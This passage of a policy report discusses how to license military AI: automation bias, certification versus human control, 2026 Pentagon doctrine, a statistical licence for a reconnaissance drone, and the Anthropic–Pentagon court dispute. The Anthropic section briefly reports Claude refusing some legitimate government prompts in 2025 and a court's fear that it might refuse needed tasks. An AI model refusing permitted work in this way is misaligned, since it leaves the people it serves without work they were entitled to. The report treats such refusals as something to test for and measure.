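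Robert Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University, warns in Lushenko, Sparrow and Henschke's *AI, Trust, Culture, and the Military (Part 2)* that people who grow up with a technology can become less critical of it than they should be. Surveys can help an authority predict whether people will resist or welcome a system, but only tests of the system can establish how much they should rely on it.

DARPA's In the Moment programme, which began in 2022, studies when people will delegate a decision to a machine. It uses battlefield triage, where experienced medics may disagree about whom to treat first and testers have no agreed right answer. Researchers try to measure what guides a trusted medic's choices, build software that chooses in a similar way, and find out whether people are more willing to delegate to it. They score the software on how closely it resembles a trusted person, instead of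 using the answer key that a normative oracle would require. The method could be useful where experts legitimately differ. It could also make people comfortable with software that copies a trusted person's mistakes, so an authority would still need to check what happens to patients.

Researchers did not observe experienced officers making decisions, which is a large gap in all this evidence. The officers filled in questionnaires, and the people whose decisions were observed were civilians and trainees. The West Point cadets spent about 12 minutes on the aircraft task and earned 0.1 per cent of the points in a course for it. Lushenko acknowledges that his survey did not reproduce the lack of sleep and the anxiety of a crisis. Pressure could lead a commander to accept a proposal because there is no time to check it or, as on the Vincennes, to reject a correct one. Exercises with tired staffs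 and realistic deadlines would provide much better evidence than another survey.

### Certify beforehand or control in the moment

Many campaigners want "meaningful human control" over every autonomous weapon. Mary Cummings, a robotics professor and former US Navy fighter pilot, argues in Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019) that meaningful human certification would do more good. "Human control" could describe someone who launches a weapon from 4,000 miles away, or someone who watches it until impact and has a few seconds to call it off. Cummings thinks people under that kind of pressure are in a poor position to make life-and-death decisions, and uses two military accidents to show why.

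In April 1994 the pilots of two American F-15 fighters patrolling a no-fly zone over northern Iraq mistook two US Army Black Hawk helicopters for Iraqi Hinds and shot them down, killing all 26 people on board. A controller on a radar aircraft had cleared the helicopters to enter the zone, but another controller on the same aircraft, who was talking to the fighters, did not know this. One investigation found 130 human errors. Humans were fully in control, in the sense that campaigners usually mean, but this did not prevent the shootdown.

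In May 1999 an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three journalists. The intended target was a Yugoslav supply warehouse about 500 yards away. The CIA had supplied the wrong coordinates, partly because of faulty maps, and the review process did not catch the mistake. Planners usually have days or weeks to prepare a strike on a building, and the key decision in this one came long before the pilot released the bomb.

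Cummings proposes two layers of certification. In the first, senior people certify that a target is legitimate and state the conditions under which it stays legitimate. In the second, engineers show that the weapon can identify and engage such targets better than a human would in similar circumstances. In Cummings's view, the Tomahawk cruise missile meets this standard for fixed, well-mapped targets. Software that has to recognise moving targets did not meet it in 2019. Image recognition has improved greatly since then, but an authority would still need results for the particular weapon and setting.

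The main objection is that nobody can certify every detail of an attack in advance. Certifiers might establish that a missile hits the right building 99 times in 100, but not that no family will take shelter there tonight, or that destroying the building will still be worth the harm tomorrow. Somebody has to judge those things shortly before the attack, with current information. The embassy bombing also counts against Cummings's proposal, because the failure occurred at the human certification stage and a perfectly certified weapon would have hit the embassy just as accurately.

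Cummings concedes that people make mistakes in choosing targets, and that engineers do not know how to test these systems for every unforeseen condition. The point about timing remains persuasive. A person with seconds to decide, several aircraft to watch and a missile in flight provides little protection. The case for certification is strongest for facts that testers can establish beforehand, such as how often the software mistakes a lorry for a launcher. The officer should have enough time to check facts that change, such as who is near the target now. A licence can state what testers have established and what the officer must still confirm.

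### The 2026 targeting doctrine

American doctrine may soon give people less to decide. In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its publication on how forces choose targets. According to the Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, a new chapter on the future describes humans as initiating actions today, but envisages "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It also suggests that the speed of future war may require completely autonomous systems.

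The document also warns the military against over-relying on AI output without human oversight, and makes commanders responsible for complying with the law of war whatever tools they use. It calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but does not supply them. The Pentagon responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. The document is unclassified but not public, so outsiders cannot check whether it defines "monitoring".

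The change from initiating to monitoring changes the mistakes people are likely to make. An officer who must approve proposals can err by accepting a bad one, while one who monitors can also err by doing nothing because no alert appeared, which researchers call an error of omission. Kahn and colleagues state that their experiment could not measure such errors, since participants could change an answer only after receiving advice. The best observed evidence on military automation bias therefore does not cover one of the main dangers of the monitoring role described in the doctrine.

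Workload will make monitoring harder. Suppose a proper check of one proposed action takes 90 seconds. An officer could check at most 40 actions an hour, so if there were 60, at least a third would go ahead without a proper check. The Lieber Institute warns that putting a human on the loop does not guarantee real judgement, particularly when one operator supervises several systems at high speed.

More AI could help with some of this. Targeting experts told Bloomberg that software might compare proposed targets with public sources such as Google Maps and flag anomalies for a person to review. Such a check might have caught the mistake in Belgrade. It would be simpler to test than target recognition, because testers could give it known schools, hospitals and embassies and count how many it flagged. But officers might assume that any unflagged target was safe to strike, including a school that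 opened after the last map update.

### What this asks of a licence

A licence for target-proposing software should specify who may use it, by role and by the test they have passed. Attending a course should not be enough to qualify. If Horowitz and Kahn are right that people with a little knowledge of AI tend to trust it too readily, a short introduction to AI could make some officers more credulous. However, their study measured general background, not training on a particular system.

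Testers could measure reliance directly by planting errors among genuine proposals. If a team rejected all 59 planted errors, the zero-failure rule would support the claim that the team accepts fewer than 5 per cent of such errors. Testers would have to spread the errors over many officers, because 59 correct rejections by one captain would be evidence only about that captain. They should also make the errors rare, since people become less watchful when a system is nearly always right. With one error in every 100 proposals and one minute per proposal, the test would take about 98 hours, or roughly ten hours each for ten officers. That is a reasonable amount of time to spend testing software that an army will use to choose targets.

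The authority should repeat the test after a major upgrade, even if the new version is better. Suppose the old software was wrong in 50 of every 1,000 proposals and officers caught 90 per cent of the errors, so five got through. The new version is wrong in only 20, but officers have come to trust it and catch only half of the errors, so ten get through, twice as many as before.

Commanders also need limits that they can apply without a degree in statistics. "Do not use outside the training distribution" is accurate but useless at a command post. A usable set of limits might read:

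- use only for vehicles on bare ground, in daylight;
- in snow, identify vehicles without the software;
- allow no more than 30 proposals an hour for each trained officer;
- confirm within ten minutes of a strike that the target has not moved and that no civilians have arrived.

The second line gives the officer something to do when the software is unreliable, which a general warning does not. The officer will need regular practice without the software to stay good at it.

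The system should warn the officer when conditions leave the licensed range, because the officer may be busy with something else. A run-time monitor could measure snow cover in each image and withhold proposals when it exceeds a set limit. The Lieber Institute describes monitors that hand control back to the operator when autonomy software reaches its limits. The handover has to come early enough for the operator to understand the situation. A drone that flies itself for two hours and returns control four seconds before it reaches a power line will probably still crash, even though its design satisfies the rule.

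Testers need to examine the warnings as a separate part of the system. Operators learn to dismiss warnings after too many false alarms, and they may believe all is well when a monitor has failed silently. It would be safer if the screen displayed a positive indication, such as "snow check working, image within limits", and the licence required officers to stop using the proposals when that indication disappeared. No monitor will recognise every change that matters, so an officer who sees something odd should have the authority to suspend use of the software without first proving that it is wrong.

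## How the mission sets the terms of the licence

A captain about to lead a company across a bridge needs to know whether an enemy is waiting there and whether a drone's report is good enough to act on, not how good the drone is in general. Tate and colleagues wrote that a licence reflects a sufficient degree of assurance "for the purposes at hand". A licensing authority could therefore start with the captain's decision and work back to the evidence that would justify it.

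### The bridge

Suppose a drone films a bridge and both banks and reports either "clear" or "threat". The company crosses if the report is "clear". A false alarm delays the company, but a miss, where the drone reports "clear" when a threat is present, can send it into an ambush. So the captain depends mainly on the drone rarely missing a threat.

Testers measure the miss rate by hiding soldiers and vehicles near a bridge, because trials at an empty bridge can reveal only false alarms. In 59 daytime trials with a threat present, the drone misses none, so by the zero-failure rule testers can be 95 per cent confident that its miss rate is below 5 per cent. At night they have time for only 20 trials. The drone again misses none, but with the same confidence testers can rule out only miss rates above about 14 per cent.

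The miss rate is the chance of a "clear" report when a threat is present. The captain needs the chance of a threat when the report is "clear", which also depends on how common threats are. Let π be the chance of a threat before the drone flies, and m the miss rate. If the drone gives no false alarms:

chance of a threat after "clear" = πm / (πm + 1 − π)

Suppose intelligence officers put π at 30 per cent. Of 1,000 such bridges, 300 have a threat and 700 do not. By day the drone misses at most 15 of the 300, so at most 15 of its 715 "clear" reports are wrong, or about 2 per cent. At night it might miss 42, so 42 of its 742 "clear" reports would be wrong, or about 6 per cent. These percentages are very different for bridges where a threat is less or more likely.

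| Chance of a threat before the flight | After "clear" by day, at most | After "clear" at night, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.6% | 1.5% |
| 30% | 2.1% | 5.6% |
| 60% | 7.0% | 17% |

The licence should therefore state the miss rate, which the captain's staff can combine with the latest intelligence. A licence that stated "98 per cent safe" would be wrong as soon as the enemy became more active.

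False alarms make "clear" reports slightly less reliable. If the drone gave a false alarm at one empty bridge in five, the 2.1 per cent in the table would become 2.6 per cent. A third of its "threat" reports would be wrong, and captains might begin to ignore them.

Testers can use the same formula to work out how many trials they need. If the brigade would accept only a 1 per cent chance of a threat after "clear" at a typical bridge, the miss rate would have to be below about 2.4 per cent. Testers would need 126 trials without a miss to show that.

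### From the captain's decision to the terms

Each term of the licence protects something the captain relies on but cannot check from the near bank.

| Term | Wording | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Report "clear", "threat" or "cannot tell" for soldiers and vehicles at a named bridge | Testers hid soldiers and vehicles but laid no mines |
| Conditions | Daylight, dry weather, banks with grass or low scrub | The 59 trials covered nothing else |
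| Operator | A soldier who has passed a test with planted errors on this drone | The trials measured the drone and its operator together |
| Monitor | Blocks "clear" if the light is too low or the camera has not covered both banks | The captain cannot see what the camera missed |
| Expiry of a report | 15 minutes after the last image | An enemy can arrive after the drone leaves |
| Expiry of the licence | One year, or immediately after new software, a confirmed miss or a new enemy disguise | The old trials may no longer apply |

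The wording of the task matters because "clear" sounds like "safe to cross". The testers never checked whether the drone could find mines, so the captain still needs engineers to look for them.

The drone also needs a third answer, "cannot tell". With only two answers, the software would have to guess when fog covers the far bank. *Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons*, a paper from Georgetown University and the University of Iowa, suggests that testers may have to accept some risk of failure and concentrate on making systems fail "gracefully", without harming people or the wider operation. "Cannot tell" is a graceful failure because the captain then knows to send scouts.

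The 15-minute limit also comes from a simple calculation. Suppose an enemy has a 10 per cent chance of reaching an empty bridge in any given hour. Over 15 minutes the chance is about 2.6 per cent, which raises the captain's risk from 2.1 to about 4.6 per cent. By then, the age of the report adds more risk than the drone's mistakes, and a better camera would hardly help.

A confirmed miss should suspend the licence while testers look for the cause. One miss in 60 daytime trials would be consistent with a miss rate of nearly 8 per cent. If the cause turned out to be a particular camouflage net, the authority could restore the licence but exclude areas where the enemy uses that net, provided that intelligence officers could identify those areas.

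### How high should the bar be?

The authority could set one limit for all reconnaissance drones, such as a miss rate below 5 per cent. Manufacturers would know years ahead what they had to achieve, and a general could not lower the requirement to rush a favoured programme through. But a 5 per cent miss rate leaves a risk of about half a per cent at a quiet bridge and 7 per cent at a dangerous one. The limit could also keep a useful drone out of service for missions where a miss would only cause an hour's delay.

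A relative standard would require the drone to do at least as well as whatever it replaces. *Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons* recommends that testers compare a system with the alternatives, including a human, in each environment where it would be used. Cummings's demand that a weapon identify targets better than a person would is also a relative standard. Suppose the alternative at the bridge is a pair of scouts who miss 10 per cent of threats and sometimes get shot. Rejecting a drone that misses 8 per cent because the limit is 5 per cent would put both the scouts and the company in more danger.

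However, armies seldom measure how often scouts miss threats. If scouts missed two threats in 20 trials, their true miss rate could be anywhere from about 1 to 32 per cent, which is too wide a range for a useful comparison. Even if the drone and the scouts have the same average miss rate, the drone can still have a weakness that an enemy could exploit, such as missing every vehicle under one type of net.

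The remaining option is to set the required standard according to what is at stake. In *A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues propose rating each risk as negligible, low, high or extreme, using a grid of five levels of severity and five bands of likelihood. Under this approach, a drone that checks for mud can be less accurate than one that checks for ambushes, and officials must explain why they accept a risk.

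Their illustrative grid is too coarse for the bridge. Each band of likelihood covers 20 percentage points, so risks of 2 and 6 per cent fall in the same band, and both rate as "low" even for the most severe harm. Blanchard and colleagues offer the grid only as a starting point and mention continuous scales as an alternative. They would also adjust for the quality of the evidence, so that a low probability with weak support might count the same as a higher one with strong support. This could move the night flights up to "high". But the 14 per cent limit already allows for the small number of trials, so the authority should avoid penalising the drone for it twice.

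One proposed way to decide how much risk is tolerable is to calculate a ratio. The numerator is the damage to a legal principle, such as the duty to distinguish civilians from combatants, multiplied by the weight of that principle. The denominator is the importance of the military interest in the particular case, multiplied by its weight. The proposal includes no numbers because there is no agreed basis for them. This is the main weakness of a standard based on stakes, since an officer who badly wants the drone can always claim that the mission is more important.

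For the bridge, a combination would probably work best. The stakes would determine the permitted miss rate before anyone knew which drone had applied. The comparison with scouts would then show whether refusing the drone would leave soldiers worse off. A fixed limit makes most sense for harm to civilians, because they gain nothing from the mission and have no say in how important it is judged to be.

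### When delay is the greater risk

The counter-drone memo makes officials record delay as a "risk of inaction". The Department of War (2026), as the administration now calls the Department of Defense, took a more general position in its AI strategy of 9 January, in which Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He also wanted to remove "blockers" in areas including testing and certification, and set up a board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not imposed by statute. The board could therefore waive the requirements of a licensing scheme that rested only on department policy.

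The bridge example can test the claim about delay. Suppose an ambush would cause 20 casualties on average and, before any flight, the chance of a threat is 30 per cent. The captain can cross now without the drone, send the drone now, or send it at dawn. After either flight, the company crosses only if the report is "clear".

| Choice | Chance of a threat when crossing | Expected casualties from ambush | Cost of waiting |
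|---|---|---|---|
| Cross now without the drone | 30% | 6.0 | None |
| Cross at night after "clear" | Up to 5.6% | Up to 1.1 | None |
| Cross at dawn after "clear" | Up to 2.1% | Up to 0.4 | Whatever happens before dawn |

Waiting for daylight reduces the expected loss from an ambush by about 0.7 casualties. If a platoon on the far bank is under fire and will probably lose three soldiers before dawn, the captain should send the drone now and cross if it reports "clear". If nothing urgent is happening there, the captain should wait. Whether delay is worse than error therefore depends on the mission, and no department can decide it for every mission in advance.

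The argument for speed is much stronger when companies would otherwise cross with no reconnaissance. If an authority withheld the imperfect drone at night and companies kept crossing in the dark without it, their expected loss would be 6.0 casualties instead of 1.1 or less, and more soldiers would probably die.

More testing can still be worth the wait. Another 39 night trials would bring the total to 59 and take about ten nights at four trials a night. They might show that captains should not rely on the drone, though they would not improve it. A drone that missed one threat in eight would have about a 7 per cent chance of passing the first 20 trials, but it would almost certainly fail at least one of the next 39. Meanwhile, units could use the drone by day.

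Rushing can also provoke an opponent to rush. *Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons* warns that talk of an arms race may lead other states to deploy AI-enabled weapons without sufficient testing. If two armies each cut their night trials from 59 to 20 because they fear the other, both will know less about their own drones without gaining a lead.

### Who decides that the evidence is enough?

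Four parties could claim this decision. The manufacturer knows how the drone was built and trained, but wants to sell it. Testers can measure the miss rate, but that doesn't determine how many misses are acceptable. The commander knows how urgent tonight's crossing is, but has no time to review 59 trials. A licensing authority can weigh the results against the mission and has no sales target or programme to defend.

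It therefore makes sense for the authority to decide whether the evidence supports a type of mission, and for the commander to decide whether to fly a particular one. Neither should decide alone how much risk civilians must bear. Blanchard and colleagues would have a forum that represents many interests decide how much risk from autonomous weapons is tolerable, and they count civilian populations and humanitarian organisations among those affected. They admit that the affected community is hard to define internationally. A national legislature could make some of these decisions, such as setting the fixed limit for civilian harm.

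In 2026 the AI company Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed over a similar question. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. Anthropic's terms for military users prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon wanted no such limits, and its January strategy required officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days.

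Anthropic's chief executive refused in a public statement on 26 February, *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). He accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and that fully autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence. But he described today's leading AI systems as "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". Anthropic had offered to work with the department on reliability, but according to Amodei the department had not accepted.

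Hegseth replied on X the next day, accusing Anthropic of trying "to seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military" and demanding unrestricted access for every lawful purpose. He ordered the department to designate the company a supply chain risk, and President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using its products. These statements appear in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which also describes a meeting on 24 February at which Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that other suppliers had never raised them.

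The two sides were partly arguing about different things. Hegseth's test was whether a use is lawful, while Amodei's objection to autonomous weapons was about whether the product works. A use can be lawful in principle even if a particular system isn't capable of it. The two questions overlap for autonomous weapons, because an attack may be unlawful if the weapon cannot tell soldiers from civilians where the commander uses it.

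Amodei's public statement included no error rates or test results, and Hegseth did not respond to the point about reliability in his post. A manufacturer's warning about its own product deserves attention, especially when giving it puts an agreement worth up to $200 million at risk. But Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude, and its objection to surveillance was partly about democratic values. A licensing authority should treat such a warning as a strong reason to test the product and refuse a licence until someone has tested it.

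In a case over the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its criticism. A Pentagon memo had warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation, but the court found it undisputed that the company cannot access, change or shut down a model once it is deployed. Cloud providers and the Pentagon test each new Claude model before its operational use, without Anthropic's supervision.

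The latest ruling, on 25 September, went the other way. The federal appeals court in Washington upheld a separate supply chain designation, made under a different law, by two votes to one. The majority held that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude not to perform tasks the department considered necessary (ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026), this law requires no hostile intent, and the majority thought that Claude's training could constrain operations even if Anthropic had no access afterwards. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, wrote that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (quoted in Formosa Deportiva, *Federal appeals court upholds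 Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*).

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear it (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). The press had reported no decision by early December. The California injunction against the other designation was still in force when Mondaq described the September ruling.

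Testers could investigate much of what worried the majority. Software that refuses a task halfway through a mission is undependable, whatever the reason. This could happen, since the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025, before Anthropic and its partners worked to fix the problem. Testers could run every task on the proposed licence and count refusals just as they count the drone's misses. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted that the government's record contained no explanation of why testing before deployment would not be enough to find hidden biases.

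Neither ruling decided whether Claude is reliable enough to run an autonomous weapon, and the United States has no licensing authority that would have to decide. If it had one, Anthropic and the department could each submit evidence, and the authority could grant or refuse a licence for a stated use. Anthropic could still decline to sell for that use, and the department could still buy from another supplier. Both sides already accept that the department may choose its suppliers.

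### A mission outside the licence

Commanders will sometimes need a system in conditions that its licence doesn't cover. Suppose the company must cross the bridge tonight, but the drone is licensed only for daylight. The captain may still be able to use some of its reports. If testers found no false alarms at empty bridges at night, a "threat" report is a good reason not to cross. A "clear" report is much weaker evidence, so the captain should send scouts as if the drone had not flown. If the captain calibrates reliance on each kind of report separately in this way, the drone can do little harm unless hearing "clear" makes the scouts careless.

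If there are no scouts, the captain should be able to call a duty officer at the licensing authority who has the test records. Within minutes, the officer could permit one flight. The written permission would expire at dawn and state that there were no misses in 20 night trials, which is consistent with a miss rate of up to 14 per cent. Unlike a waiver under Directive 3000.09, this procedure would show the evidence to the person taking the risk.

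When the radio fails or there is no time to call, the rules should let the captain decide and require a report afterwards. If the rules allowed no exceptions, some captains would fly the drone anyway without reporting it, and the authority would never learn how the drone performed. The authority should also use frequent requests to decide what to test. For example, if captains ask for night flights five times in a month, it should arrange more night trials.

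The authority should not accept a run of safe crossings in place of those trials. Most bridges have no threat, so most crossings would be safe even with a poor drone. If the drone missed 14 per cent of threats at night, the chance that ten crossings in a row after a "clear" report would all be safe would still be more than half. An officer who had made all ten might therefore be confident in the drone, even though the crossings were weak evidence that it could detect threats.

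### Foreseeability and responsibility

If a mission goes wrong, investigators will ask what the commander could have foreseen. If soldiers die in an ambush, the force's own disciplinary rules mostly govern the case, but if civilians are harmed, the law of war also applies. Suppose the artillery plans to destroy the bridge, and the drone must report whether any civilians are on it. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires feasible precautions to minimise harm to civilians, and Blanchard and colleagues observe that deploying an autonomous weapon without proper assessment could breach this duty.

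Lawyers judge precautions by the information reasonably available at the time, and a licence is part of that information. Suppose an officer uses the drone in daylight, within its licence and with the monitor working, and it fails to detect a family on the bridge. The officer knew such errors were possible but had no sign of this one, so following the licence would be good evidence of reasonable care, though not a complete defence. If a second camera showed a bus approaching, the officer should have stopped the attack, whatever the drone reported.

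An officer who fires after a night report without checking any other way is in a weaker position. The licence stated that nobody had shown the drone could reliably detect people in the dark. The officer could not have known the exact miss rate, but could easily have foreseen that the drone might miss someone.

Responsibility can also lie with people far from the bridge. Suppose testers knew that the drone overlooked people under market awnings, and the authority left this out of the licence. The officer could not have foreseen that error, but the testers and the authority could. It is much less clear whether a court could hold them liable. Blanchard and colleagues list uncertain liability among the factors that increase the overall risk of autonomous weapons.

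Command responsibility is a narrower doctrine. Under the statute of the International Criminal Court, a military commander can be criminally responsible for crimes by forces under the commander's control if the commander knew or should have known about the crimes and failed to take reasonable measures to prevent or punish them. It does not fit a drone's mistake well, because a drone cannot commit a crime. It could apply to a colonel who does nothing on learning that a subordinate keeps shelling bridges after unlicensed night reports, if the subordinate's conduct is itself criminal.

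Precise licences make more errors foreseeable to commanders, which gives manufacturers and authorities a way to shift blame. They could attach 300 warnings to the drone and, after almost any accident, point to one that the captain had ignored. A warning should count against a commander only if they had a realistic chance to read it, check whether it applied and act differently.
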